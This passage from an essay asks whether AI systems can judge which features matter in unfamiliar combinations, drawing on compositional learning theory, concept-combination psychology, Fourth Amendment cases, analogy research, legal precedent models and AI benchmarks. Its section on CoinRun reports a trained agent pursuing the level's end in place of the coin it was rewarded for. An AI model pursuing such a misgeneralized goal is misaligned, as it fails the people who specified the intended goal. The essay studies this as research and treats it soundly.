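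Their main theorem covers what such a model does with a new combination. It adds up a value for each component and a value for each group of components that occurred together in training, and it can do nothing else. With two components, z₁ and z₂, its answer to a case from training is

f(z₁, z₂) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂).

The last term lets the model memorise any answer, including the danger of a mixture it has seen. If two components have never occurred together, that term is missing, and the model adds the other two terms. When a case has more components, the model can also use the values of any pairs it has seen.

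The theorem rules out some tasks that people find easy, such as grouping by inference, where someone learns that A goes with B and B goes with C, and concludes that A goes with C. To see why adding fails, suppose A and B belong to one group and D and E to another, and the model has to score pairs it has not seen. Its scores for (A, B) and (D, E) add up to f₁(A) + f₂(B) + f₁(D) + f₂(E). Its scores for (A, E) and (D, B) have the same total, so the matching pairs can't both score high while the mismatched pairs both score low. The model can't multiply hidden values either. It can rank items, because it can store a rank for each one and subtract one rank from another.

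A model that only adds can handle some of Dancy's switching reasons. In one of Lippl and Stachenfeld's tasks, a context cue determines which of two features matters. The model can store a value for each pairing of cue and feature, and set it to zero wherever the feature is irrelevant. In principle it could learn in this way that humour counts at a party and not at a funeral, as long as its training included humour in both places. But if two cues mean the same thing and a feature has occurred with only one of them, the model can't apply what it learned to the other cue, as a person who saw that the cues were equivalent would.

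Even when these models can solve a task, they may not find the solution. Models that learned to add hidden values but also stored whole pairs gave answers that were too small for new pairs. In one example, the formula gives two-thirds of the true value, or 4 instead of 6. In the hardest version of the context task, the cue alone predicted two-thirds of the training answers, and models that relied on this shortcut got every held-out case wrong. Image-recognition networks showed both weaknesses and did worse than chance on the hardest version.

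The limit applies to one way of learning, not to recombination in general. Networks that reshaped their internal representations during training solved the grouping task, because the same internal unit came to respond to all the members of a group. Language models also reshape their representations during training, but Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test any, so composition experiments on language models are needed to find out whether they can do more than add.

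### The Harvard-educated carpenter

People do more than add up the traits of each part. *Emergent Attributes in Combined Concepts* (Hampton, 1996) recounts a 1990 study in which the psychologists Ziva Kunda, Dale Miller and Theresa Claire asked people to describe members of odd combinations of social groups, such as a Harvard-educated carpenter. People tended to explain how someone could be both, for example by suggesting that the carpenter might have dropped out of college, lost faith in the business world, or wanted to build very fine furniture. Psychologists call such traits emergent attributes when people ascribe them to the combination but to neither part.

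People seem to look for explanations when a combination surprises them. *Judging Compound Social Categories* (Groom, Sherman and colleagues, 2005) adds, from the same study, that people credited blind marathon runners with great courage but offered fewer explanations for Harvard-educated lawyers. *Coherent and Creative Conceptual Combinations* (Thagard, 1997) suggests that people first try to fit the usual associations of the parts together, and turn to explanation or analogy when the fit is poor. Thagard saw the phrase "web potato" on a magazine cover and could not make sense of it until he remembered "couch potato".

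How often attributes emerge depends heavily on the parts. When Hampton studied everyday categories, such as birds that are also pets, only 3 of 174 attributes passed his strict test for emergence. Social categories produce many more. In an experiment he describes, Hastie, Schroeder and Weber had people rate combinations and their parts on 15 scales, such as warm to cold. The share of ratings that fell outside the range set by the two parts was 23% for pairs that go together, such as a feminist social worker, and 33% for pairs that clash, such as a Republican social worker. No average of the two parts could produce a rating outside that range, although a sum could.

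Causal knowledge of the parts explains only some of this, though supporters of the sufficiency claim would like it to explain everything. People who imagine a pet snake suppose it has no venom gland, which they can infer from what they know about snakes, homes and owners. But when people say that pet birds talk, they are remembering parrots, which are a precedent for the combination itself. They couldn't have inferred it from what they know about pets and birds in general.

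Causal knowledge of the parts can also help people see what needs explaining without settling the explanation. Hampton asked people to imagine impossible objects, including one that was both a book and a lampshade. Two people noticed the fire risk, but one said the object would catch fire and the other said it was fire-resistant. In another study, people who took the point of view of an Oxford graduate put a fellow graduate's factory job down to laziness, disaffection or mental illness, while people who took a factory worker's point of view put it down to failure.

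Quinn, Hutter and colleagues (2009), in *Causal reasoning and social-category combination*, point out that the evidence for causal reasoning had come mainly from people's own accounts of their thinking. People may also skip causal reasoning when they can remember an example. Groom and colleagues asked students to rate either male or female elementary schoolteachers as a group, and then one such teacher they had known. Among those rating men, the less familiar combination, 80% said they had already been thinking of that teacher when they rated the group, compared with 16% of those rating women. These studies also measured what people believed about a combination without checking whether it was true, so people who see that a Harvard-educated carpenter needs explaining may still be wrong about the carpenter.

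### Four months of phone records

Judges have had to decide whether two features that didn't matter separately could matter together. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts government searches, for which police generally need a warrant. Getting information counts as a search if it intrudes on what people can reasonably expect to keep private. Two cases from the 1970s, *United States v. Miller* and *Smith v. Maryland*, excluded from this protection information people had voluntarily given to someone else, such as bank records and the phone numbers they dialled. Lawfare explains this rule, the third-party doctrine, by saying that people lose privacy in information when they hand it over. A 1983 decision, *United States v. Knotts*, also excluded a car's movements on public roads.

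*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) combined the two. Investigators had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's location records from his phone companies without a warrant. A third party held the records, and much of what they showed had happened in public. The precedents gave no protection on either count, so adding them up would give none here. The Supreme Court nevertheless held, five to four, that the government had carried out a search. Chief Justice Roberts, in a passage quoted in the American Constitution Society's *Carpenter Fails to Cabin Katz as Miller Grinds to a Halt*, saw "a world of difference" between the limited records in the old cases and an exhaustive record of where someone had been.

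Under the mosaic theory, a collection of harmless observations can amount to a search. As Tokson (2020) explains in *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter*, tracking a car for three months might require a warrant even if tracking it for three minutes would not. The theory comes from *United States v. Maynard* (2010), in which a federal appeals court considered four weeks of GPS tracking. The court gave an example of an interaction in the strict sense. A woman's visit to a gynaecologist reveals little, but that visit followed by a trip to a baby shop a few weeks later reveals much more.

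Judge David Sentelle, of the same court, rejected this with an additive argument. One observation of a car on the highway doesn't violate the Fourth Amendment, so many observations don't either, since any number of zeros add up to zero. Some of his colleagues saw a constitutional issue because the whole reveals more than the sum of its parts, a view that Lawfare notes he rejected. His argument concerns only whether the observations violate the amendment, not how much they reveal together. Established practice supported him on that question, because courts had until then judged each step of an investigation separately.

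The law professor Orin Kerr defends that older method. In *Applying the Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, Kerr (2011) asked how much tracking was enough to become a search. In a later article, *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, he urged courts to reject the theory, partly because they would have to answer a long list of new questions. *Carpenter* left some of these open. The majority said that seven days of records were enough, and Justice Gorsuch asked in dissent why the number was not ten, three or one. Tokson found that some lower courts later accepted the mosaic theory while others rejected it.

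Justice Kennedy argued in a dissent, which two other justices joined, that precedent had already decided the case, because location records were business records like any others and *Miller* and *Smith* covered them. (Formal models of legal precedent try to specify exactly when past cases force an outcome.) Justice Gorsuch also dissented, but he disagreed with Kennedy about the third-party rule itself. According to *SCOTUS rejects warrantless cellphone location tracking in Carpenter v. United States*, his dissent reads like a concurrence, and he wanted the Court to re-examine that rule.

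A supporter of the sufficiency claim can say that familiar parts did settle *Carpenter*, provided the reasoner chose the right ones. The majority's reasons were all familiar: the records followed people into homes and doctors' offices, they let police trace anyone's past movements, and hardly anyone can manage without a phone. Together with the amendment's purpose of protecting people from arbitrary intrusion, those facts explain why the combination matters. But the dissenters knew the same facts and purpose, and they disagreed with the majority about whether the combination raised anything that the older cases had not settled. Neither the facts nor the older cases could settle that disagreement.

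The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the subject in June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, police obtained a warrant that required Google to produce data on phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery, which led them to Okello Chatrie. The Court held that acquiring his location data was a search, although the case concerned only about two hours of it. The vote was six to three, and Justice Alito wrote in dissent that Chatrie had no expectation of privacy (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Court did not decide whether the warrant was reasonable and sent that question back to the appeals court (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy*, 2026).

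*Chatrie* changes what *Carpenter* is an example of. The government had argued that two hours of location records were too few to amount to a search, and the Court replied that the amendment applies whatever the quantity of information. If two hours are enough, the accumulation of months of observations can't be the only reason location records are special. A phone's location history is now a part that counts by itself, much as ammonia does on a label, although in 2018 it looked like an interaction between old parts.

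This time the justices also had a precedent for the combination. They found that everything *Carpenter* relied on applied at least as strongly to Google's data, which recorded a phone's position to within about twenty metres some 720 times a day, compared with 101 times a day in the phone companies' records. This is the easier of the two situations for the sufficiency claim, because the interaction is of a kind already seen. Even so, before the case reached the Supreme Court, the full appeals court split evenly on whether there had been a search at all.

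## The objection that choosing an analogy already requires knowing what matters

The justices in *Carpenter* disagreed about which likenesses to the older cases counted. Some critics think every analogy runs into this difficulty. If they are right, analogy can't support the third premise of the sufficiency claim, that the reasoner can find the right decomposition unaided. The argument goes like this:

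1. An analogy carries a conclusion from a known case to a new one because the two are alike.
2. Any two cases are alike in countless respects and different in countless others.
3. So likeness alone favours no source over any other, and a reasoner needs one that is like the new case in the respects that matter.
4. Picking those respects is a relevance judgment about the new case.
5. But the reasoner wanted the analogy in order to make that judgment.

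Suppose the user in the laptop example once threw away another answering machine message, from a dentist's receptionist confirming an appointment. It was the same kind of file as her mother's message, and about as long, old and out of date. Stan Beaton's lost greeting was on a phone company's system in England and belonged to a stranger. The dentist's message shares more features with her mother's message, so by that count it is the closer source, and a comparison with it supports deletion. An assistant would choose Beaton's greeting if it thought to ask whose voice was on the recording, but then it would already know what mattered and would hardly need the analogy.

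### Countless likenesses

The second step comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack" in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*. One of his arguments is that if every class of things counts as a property its members share, any two things share the same number of properties as any other two. In a world of three things, each pair shares two classes, one containing only that pair and one containing all three things. In a world of n things, each pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² classes. With 20 things, that is 2¹⁸ = 262,144 shared properties for every pair, so two peas have no more in common than a pea and a piano.

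Most of these properties are junk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Fodor's example of the "fridgeon", which is any particle that exists while Fodor's fridge is on, so flipping the switch changes every particle in the universe. Some philosophers reply to Goodman that only genuine properties count towards similarity, and that in genuine respects blue is more like purple than like yellow. This solves the problem of counting shared properties, but it doesn't help much with making a decision.

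Goodman's examples show that which things are most alike depends on who is comparing them and when. At an airport check-in, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers about who owns them and where they are going. Goodman also imagines three glasses, one of water, one of hydrochloric acid and one of water with a drop of red dye. The water and the acid look the same, but for a thirsty person the two glasses of water are more alike. He considers weighting each shared property by its importance, but objects that importance varies "with every shift of context and interest". Anyone who could set the weights correctly for a new situation would already have judged what is relevant.

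### Evidence from anywhere

Fodor reached a similar conclusion. *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) argues that some mental processes, such as early vision and working out the grammar of a sentence, are manageable because they draw on a limited store of information. Forming a belief is different, because nobody can rule out in advance that some distant fact will be evidence. Fodor's purest example was analogy. Someone puzzled by heat may get help from what they know about water, though nothing about heat suggests looking there. On this view, analogy is an especially hard case of the frame problem, and offering it as the solution only moves the difficulty to finding a source for the analogy.

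Fast search doesn't solve Fodor's puzzle of how a reasoner would work out that, of all things, bananas and mandolins bear on its problem. Shanahan and Baars (2005) point out in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem* that searching a very large store of information can take little computation. A computer can find an entry in a sorted index of a billion in about 30 steps, since each step halves what is left. But a search engine finds the pages about bananas and mandolins only after someone has typed in both words, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

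According to Fodor, saying that people stop looking at some point and accept the mistakes doesn't solve the problem either, because a rule for stopping has to specify what is worth considering, and how to do that was the original question. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry was more favorable to accepting imperfect reasoning, but it identified no obvious compromise of this sort for analogy.

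### The dispute over hand-made descriptions

Gentner's structure-mapping theory selects relations by how well they connect to one another. It does not by itself break the circle, because it selects them from a description that somebody has to supply. In *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) attacked much of the AI research of the time on these grounds. They argued that programs which start from hand-coded descriptions skip high-level perception, the step from raw data to an abstract grasp of a situation, which they considered the hardest part of thinking.

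One program they criticized was the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), which is based on Gentner's theory. They complained that such programs use small descriptions that "have the relevant information selected and ready for immediate use". If a programmer gives SME the sun's mass and attraction but leaves out its age, its spots and its place in the galaxy, the programmer has already done much of the selecting. They also didn't think a separate module could prepare the descriptions in advance, because what people notice about one thing depends on what they are comparing it with.

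Their alternative was Copycat, a program that solves letter puzzles. For example, if abc changes to abd, what should aabbcc change to? Copycat builds its description of the letters while it compares them. It may treat aabbcc as three pairs instead of six letters, in which case the natural answer is aabbdd.

Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998), in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, replied that SME's descriptions typically contained irrelevant facts and misleading matches, which the program had to sort out. They also made the same objection to Copycat, whose designers had set by hand which non-identical ideas, such as "next letter" and "previous letter", could match and how easily. Copycat could not make a match between kinds of statement that its designers had not foreseen.

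Their main example was PHINEAS, a program that used SME to learn physics. In one test it received a description of how temperatures change when a hot brick is put into cold water. PHINEAS had no theory of heat, so it searched its solved examples for similar behaviour and found one in which liquid flows until two pressures are equal. SME matched pressure with temperature, and PHINEAS proposed a new process in which something flows from the brick to the water. It then had to identify what the flow passes through. Its stored facts included that a pipe is a kind of connection and that a thing immersed in water touches it, so it could treat contact as the path. Finally, it ran a simulation to check that the new theory explained the temperatures.

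This is a good answer to the accusation that the programmers had done all the work, since nobody had told PHINEAS that heat is like a liquid, but it is a weaker answer to the circularity argument. PHINEAS stored its examples by type of behaviour, in a vocabulary specific to physical systems, and Forbus and colleagues called this method of retrieval the least psychologically plausible part of the program. They also accepted that the outcome of a comparison depends crucially on the descriptions that go into it. They said they had never claimed that SME discovered the analogy between the atom and the solar system, because discovering it would include thinking of the solar system in the first place.

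Forbus and colleagues argued more directly against the circle, citing an experiment by the psychologist Douglas Medin and others. People looked at a drawing of a creature whose hand had three clear bumps and an ambiguous fourth. Those who compared it with a three-pronged creature said both had three prongs, and those who compared it with a four-pronged creature said both had four. So a reasoner doesn't need to know every relevant respect beforehand, because the comparison can bring out some of them. This weakens the fourth step of the circularity argument. But the experimenters chose what to compare the drawing with, whereas a reasoner in a new situation also has to find something to compare it with.

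MAC/FAC (for "many are called, few are chosen"), Forbus and colleagues' model of how people find an analogy, runs a quick, crude test on everything in memory and passes only the most promising cases to SME. In the laptop example, a test based on surface features would pick the dentist's message, and Beaton's greeting might never reach SME.

### Many searches at once

Shanahan and Baars thought that Fodor and Dennett had made the search look harder than it is by imagining a single process that examines items one at a time. They called the design of Dennett's robot absurd. Their alternative came from Baars's global workspace theory, in which the brain runs many specialist processes at once. These processes compete for access to a shared workspace, which broadcasts the winner's information to all the others. The others may then contribute information of their own.

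Their example is a person who sees an elephant in an inkblot. On the serial picture, the person would have to check whether the blot is a face, then a butterfly, and so on through everything they have ever seen. On the parallel picture, a specialist for elephant shapes is always running and responds strongly to this blot while the other specialists don't, so the person can see the elephant without first ruling out the butterfly.

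But something has to determine which specialist wins. In a footnote, Shanahan and Baars suggest that each process could assign a value to its own relevance, with the highest value winning. An elephant specialist can base this value on the inkblot's shape, but they acknowledge that this is literal similarity, not true analogy. A bereavement specialist would have to assign itself a high value when a forty-second audio file from 2009 came up for deletion. Parallel processing would let it do so quickly, but doesn't explain how it would identify the file as relevant.

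They were also frank about the computing costs. In ARCS, a model of how people retrieve analogies, the time needed to set up the possible matches grows in the worst case in proportion to

n² × m⁴,

where n is the number of stored cases and m is the number of statements in the largest one. Doubling the number of cases therefore quadruples that part of the work, which is awkward when the frame problem is about very large numbers of cases. Shanahan and Baars preferred another model, LISA, which retrieves in parallel and then maps one small piece at a time. Their argument does undermine Fodor's claim that reasoning of this kind is beyond computation. It leaves open where the specialists' values come from.

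### Likeness learned from examples

Training adjusts a language model to predict text, and in the process the model comes to represent things as alike when they have similar consequences for the text that follows. How it represents a word also depends on the surrounding passage, so a suitcase can resemble other heavy objects in a passage about loading a plane and its owner's other possessions in a passage about lost property. No programmer has to choose the relevant facts, although the person who writes the prompt may still choose some of them.

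This is a serious reply to the circularity argument, and Goodman partly anticipated it. He suspected that people learn what to count as similar by making predictions, rather than using similarity to guide their predictions. Something like this may be true of lawyers. *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, an article in the University of Chicago Law Review, argues that legal analogy starts with a perception of similarity shaped by the lawyer's knowledge and training. If so, the first four steps of the argument can be true and the fifth still false. To choose an analogy, a reasoner needs a sense of which respects matter, but it can bring that sense from earlier cases and use the analogy to work out something else, such as how badly the user would take the loss.

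The reply assumes that whatever made certain respects matter in the training cases will also make them matter in the new one. Goodman illustrated the problem with a graph on which several dots lie along a straight line. The next dot might continue the line or fall far above it. Either way, it would be like the earlier dots, because some curve passes through them all. "No matter what happens," he wrote, "the future will be in some way like the past." Training leads a network to favour one way of continuing the pattern, but the training cases alone can't show that the next case will follow it.

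This assumption is weaker than it may sound, because the new case does not have to look like an old one. A model that has never read about packing for an airship trip could still learn from other aircraft that weight will matter. But the reason for caring about weight has to apply to airships too. Learned similarity is a good guide even to strange cases when the reason carries over in this way. Otherwise the model gets no warning, since the wrong source will seem as similar as the right ones used to.

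### What a precedent settles

In law, we can say more exactly how far past cases apply to new ones, because courts publish their reasons and lawyers argue in detail about which similarities matter. Researchers in AI and law often describe cases by their factors. Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, define factors as stereotyped patterns of fact that tend to favour either the plaintiff or the defendant. The philosopher John Horty's reason model uses factors to specify when a precedent binds a later court.

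Suppose a bakery sues a rival for using its secret recipe. Two factors favour the bakery: the rival had promised to keep the recipe secret (p1), and the bakery kept it in a safe (p2). The bakery had also told a supplier the recipe (d1), which favours the rival. The court finds for the bakery and gives the promise as its reason. On Horty's model, the decision ranks p1 above d1, because the promise was enough to win the case despite the disclosure to the supplier.

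A later case has the promise and the supplier but no safe, or {p1; d1}. A court could find for the rival only by citing d1, which would rank d1 above p1 and contradict the precedent, so it has to find for the bakery. The missing safe makes no difference, because the first court didn't rely on it. If the later case had the safe but not the promise, {p2; d1}, the court could decide either way.

Now suppose a case includes both the promise and the supplier, and anyone could also work out the recipe by analysing the bread (d2). The precedent does not bind the court in this case, {p1; d1, d2}. It ranks the promise above telling a supplier, but not above the two defence factors together, which may outweigh the promise even if neither would alone. The court can find for the bakery. It can also find for the rival because of d1 and d2 together, which would create a new ranking for later courts to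 respect. Horty's model requires only that the court not contradict earlier decisions.

The model helps even less with a factor that no court has considered. Suppose the rival had promised secrecy and the bakery had told no supplier, but the baker had once pasted the recipe into a chatbot. If this counts as telling an outsider, it is d1 again, and the bakery must win. If it doesn't matter, the bakery wins on the promise. But if it is a new factor in the rival's favour, the court is free to decide either way. The model can't settle which description is right, because it starts from a list on which someone has already assigned each factor to a side. It shows exactly what follows from past judgments of relevance, but it can't supply the new judgment this case needs.

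### The co-pilot who wouldn't fly

The law professor Cass Sunstein thought that knowing which similarities matter required a principle, and that computers could not yet supply one. *Of Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning* (Sunstein, 2001) gives the example of an airline that fires a co-pilot for refusing to fly a plane he thinks is unsafe. Employers in Sunstein's imaginary state can generally fire people for any reason, but the courts have made exceptions for workers who refused to commit a crime, claimed compensation for an injury or helped the police. They have allowed firings for smoking on the premises, reporting a bank's possible violations to a credit bureau and political activity outside work.

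Sunstein offers two principles, both consistent with all these precedents. One forbids firing an employee for a reasonable judgment that some action is necessary to save lives. The other allows firing anyone who refuses a reasonable, job-related order that doesn't involve a crime. The co-pilot would probably keep his job under the first principle and could lose it under the second. Sunstein argues that nobody can say which precedent is closest without first choosing a principle. Choosing one means asking whether it would make flying safer, whether co-pilots would use it to delay flights without good reason, and how it fits with people's other beliefs.

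This is the circularity argument applied to law, though Sunstein doesn't take it as far as some. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that an analogy only states a conclusion, and that theory is needed to reach it. Sunstein thought this too simple, since comparing cases helps people discover which principles they are committed to. He also allowed that a precedent sometimes settles a new case because no plausible principle could distinguish the two. For example, if a worker can't be fired for helping to expose an employer's drug use, then a worker who helps to expose an employer's tax fraud must be protected too.

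Sunstein was criticizing HYPO, Kevin Ashley's program for finding and ranking precedents in trade secret disputes. He saw no reason to think that HYPO could evaluate anything. He answered "Not yet" to the question of whether computer programs could reason like lawyers, and he explicitly allowed that later programs might propose competing principles and give grounds for preferring one.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2019) were less cautious. In *Reasoning with Legal Cases*, they pointed out that some legal analogies depend on everyday facts that are not on any list of factors. A program would need comprehensive common sense to make these analogies, and they judged that analogy in novel situations would probably remain infeasible. That forecast now looks too pessimistic, because language models pick up a great deal of common sense from text. A model can readily draft both of Sunstein's principles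 and argue for either, but his objection still leaves open whether it can tell which one is better.

Experiments by Zhang and colleagues, including Ashley, concern an earlier stage of the work. The researchers tested six models on pairs of invented cases with four factors each. The easiest task was to list the distinctions, which are differences that might make the precedent a poor guide. In the bakery example, the safe is a distinction because it helped the winner of the precedent and is absent from the later case.

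A harder task was to judge whether a lawyer could emphasise or downplay a distinction. The bakery's lawyer could downplay the missing safe by arguing that the promise was also meant to keep the recipe secret. If nothing else in the case served that purpose, the rival's lawyer could emphasise the missing safe. The hardest task was to find all the significant distinctions, meaning those that one side can emphasise and the other can't downplay. The models had a chart showing which legal concerns each factor supports and how strongly, and a program worked out the right answers from fixed rules.

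The models did well at listing distinctions. They got 65% to 92% of the answers right on the second task, but only 11% to 34% on the third. They also used more reasoning on the answers they got wrong than on those they got right, which could mean that hard questions take longer.

The low scores support Sunstein less than they seem to. An answer to the third task counted as wrong if it had one distinction too many or too few, so a model could get most of them right and still score zero. The models also date from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. More importantly, the chart already specified what each factor was evidence for. The models were therefore tested on applying someone else's account of what matters, not on producing one, so even a perfect score would not have refuted Sunstein.

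A direct test would use cases like the co-pilot's, in which the precedents fit two principles that lead to opposite results. The choice between those principles depends partly on facts, such as whether flights would be safer if co-pilots could refuse to fly, and a model might be better placed than a judge to establish them. But where the disagreement is about what should count, whoever grades the answers has to choose a principle before grading them.

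## The objection that some situations are new in what counts

Sunstein's two principles give the same result for every past firing but different results for the co-pilot. More precedents of the same kind would not help anyone choose between the principles, because both would give the same result for those too. Critics of the sufficiency claim can argue that some situations are new in this way. Everything in them may be familiar, but they are the first to separate things that had always gone together.

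### The coin at the right-hand end

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character dodges monsters and pits to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program to repeat whatever earned a reward. Only reaching the coin earned a reward, and in every training level the coin lay at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent was still good at getting past obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin and headed for the end of the level.

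The training levels could not have told it which was the right thing. Suppose that

reward = b₁ × (reached the coin) + b₂ × (reached the right-hand end),

where each bracket equals 1 if the agent did so and 0 if it didn't. In training the two brackets are always equal, so the data show only that b₁ + b₂ = 10. The pairs (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5) all fit perfectly, and another million levels of the same kind would fit them just as well. This is the reverse of the problem with the household cleaners, which people had used separately but never together.

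When the training data leave open what matters, the learner's own biases determine what it chooses. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. That was a mistake only if its designers cared about lines rather than yellow things, and its training had not established which mattered.

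When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, though, the agent missed it much less often. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. Human writing is far more varied than a video game, so a supporter of the sufficiency claim can say that most features that matter appear separately somewhere in it. People have written, for example, about old files they wanted and new files they didn't. A language model is also trained on text about why people want coins, which the game-playing agent had no way of learning. The difficulty remains for features that everyone has always encountered together.

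Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has worked on a remedy called concept extrapolation, which means safely extending a concept from the situations where an agent learned it to new ones. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) let an agent explore 50 of the altered *CoinRun* levels without receiving any reward. Their algorithm compared what the agent saw there with the training levels and produced two hypotheses about the goal, which corresponded to getting the coin and going to the right. A "prudent" version of the agent pursued the average of the two. In another version, a person chose between the hypotheses after looking at one picture for each.

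A crude policy of always moving right got the coin in 55.5% of levels, a standard agent in 59.1%, the prudent agent in 65.4%, and the agent given one human choice in 71.7%. An agent can therefore discover that its goal is ambiguous before anyone tells it, which is valuable, but the best result still needed a person to say which goal was right. The algorithm is proprietary, and the test used one game with two plausible goals, whereas an assistant clearing out a laptop might have to consider many more.

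### A direction in which nothing has varied

The game-playing agent could at least see both the coin and the wall. Sometimes the feature that matters has been the same in every past case, so nobody had a reason to mention it. Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, uses "hyperpolation" to mean generalising to a case in which such a feature changes. If all the known examples lie along a straight line, interpolation is estimating what happens between two of them, extrapolation is estimating what happens further along the line, and hyperpolation is estimating what happens away from the line.

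One of Ord's examples is the patch of light that a lamp casts on a wall. Suppose the lamp is one metre from the wall and its shade lets the light out upwards in a cone. At a point x metres to the side, the lower edge of the patch is

√(x² + 1)

metres above the bulb. Someone who has measured the whole edge now wants to know where it would fall on a wall two metres away. One answer is that the curve stays the same, which puts its lowest point 1 metre above the bulb. The other is that the curve is a slice through a cone, whose height is √(x² + y²) at distance y from the lamp. That puts the lowest point at √(0 + 4) = 2 metres. Both answers fit every measurement from the first wall exactly, because y was 1 in all of them.

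The cone is the right answer, and Ord thinks people can often find answers like it by looking for a whole that is simpler than the part they have seen. The unexplained 1 in the first formula disappears, leaving only the distance from the lamp. But he admits that infinitely many other surfaces pass through the same curve. The lamp is also a favourable case, because a single wall cuts through the cone at many distances from its centre. If the new direction had a structure of its own, measurements from one wall would not reveal it. There is no particular reason to expect what matters to people to be as simple as a cone.

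Models often do well on cases outside their past experience, so such cases are not alarming in themselves. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) argues that when examples have many features, nearly every new one falls outside the region that the old ones enclose, unless the number of examples grows exponentially with the number of features. But the paper treats all cases outside that region alike. A feature that has never varied is a harder problem than one with a slightly unusual value, because its effect can't be learned from more data of the old kind.

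Ord describes one kind of AI system that does hyperpolate well. Programs that turn a photograph into a short video have to add time to a still image, and they can do it because they trained on many images together with what happened next. Supporters of the sufficiency claim can argue that a language model could learn in a similar way. Human writing includes many episodes in which people met a new dimension and argued about it, as the justices did with phone records, and a model could learn from these how people usually extend their concerns. In 2024 Ord thought general-purpose models were poor at hyperpolation, and he took their apparent lack of new results in maths or science as a suggestive sign. That evidence is out of date. Humphries (2026) says in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* that AI has since solved hundreds of the hardest problems in mathematics within a few weeks.

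### The uses of a screwdriver

The biologist Stuart Kauffman and the computer scientist Andrea Roli argue that nobody can list in advance everything a thing might be used for. A screwdriver can turn screws, open tins of paint, wedge a door, scrape off putty or, tied to a pole, spear fish. They hold that such uses have no definite number or natural order, and that nobody can deduce the next use from the earlier ones. They conclude that no rule-following procedure could produce all the uses. If they are right, a new situation may depend on a use that is missing from every list of familiar parts.

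A reasoner may still recognise a new use for a screwdriver even though nobody can list all its uses. People understand new English sentences, and nobody can list all of those either. Someone who knows how hard and thick a screwdriver is can work out that it would wedge open a door that keeps swinging shut. The argument is more troubling when the purpose is also new, because the reasoner then doesn't know which of the screwdriver's properties to think about.

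Jaeger, Riedl, the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly, in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, that no formal procedure can fully capture how an ill-defined situation is turned into a well-defined problem. An algorithm needs this done first, because it requires symbols to work on and rules for changing them, and the world doesn't come in that form. They tie this step to living things because an organism must keep rebuilding itself from its surroundings or die, which makes some things good or bad for it before it has described anything. In their view, a computer program has nothing comparable at stake and gets its problems from the people who build and use it.

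This argument resembles Dreyfus's regress and has a similar weakness. Organisms got their sense of what matters from evolution, without anyone defining the problem first, and training can likewise leave a network with standards that nobody wrote down. Requiring the assistant to have a stake of its own may also be a mistake. The user is the one who would lose her mother's voice, so the assistant needs to be sensitive to what is at stake for her, and an organism's concern for its own survival wouldn't supply that sensitivity.

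Psychologists have tested whether knowledge from text extends to unusual uses of objects. In 2000 Arthur Glenberg and David Robertson gave people sentences about someone who had no towel and dried his feet with a shirt, or with a pair of glasses. People rarely write about either use, but readers found the shirt sensible and the glasses absurd. A method that compared words by which other words appear near them in text did not distinguish the two. Cameron Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022 with newer language models. Only GPT-3 distinguished them, and it accounted for about a third of the effect on people's judgments.

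In *Reasoning about Affordances* (2025), GPT-4o reasoned better than GPT-3.5 about using a saucepan as a hammer. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself, saying in one answer that a saucepan has no flat, heavy end and in another that its flat base might work. GPT-4o picked out the heavy base and the good grip, and explained that a screwdriver isn't made for repeated blows. Both models are now obsolete, but the improvement between them came without any physical experience of handling objects.

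*CreativityBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can repurpose objects. The instructions for building it call for six uses of each part of an object, one normal and five for emergencies, along with the conditions under which each use would fail. They exclude uses that are too rare to matter in practice. This is a sensible way to get an answer key, but a perfect score would show only that an agent can find uses that a person or program had already listed. Kauffman and Roli's argument is about unlisted uses, and the only way to score those is to let the agent propose a use and then see whether it works.

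### What birds seemed to prove about flight

Felin and Holweg, in *Theory Is All You Need*, use the history of powered flight to argue that the most important judgments sometimes go against the record. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte concluded that a flying machine was impossible because no bird heavier than 50 pounds could fly. Ostriches couldn't, and turkeys and bustards struggled to take off. Lord Kelvin, a leading physicist, had "not the slightest molecule of faith" in aerial navigation. The glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal died trying to fly in 1896. In 1903, nine weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded, Samuel Langley's machine failed, and *The New York Times* guessed that success would take one million to ten million years.

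The Wrights looked at birds too, but they studied how birds position their wings when they bank and turn. They divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and built a wind tunnel, which showed that some of Lilienthal's figures for lift were too high. Felin and Holweg conclude that people can believe something before they have enough evidence for it, and then produce the evidence. They think a language model can only give back what most of its training text supports. In their thought experiment, a model is trained on everything written by 1633, and its output rejects Galileo's view and agrees with the astronomers who put the Earth at the centre.

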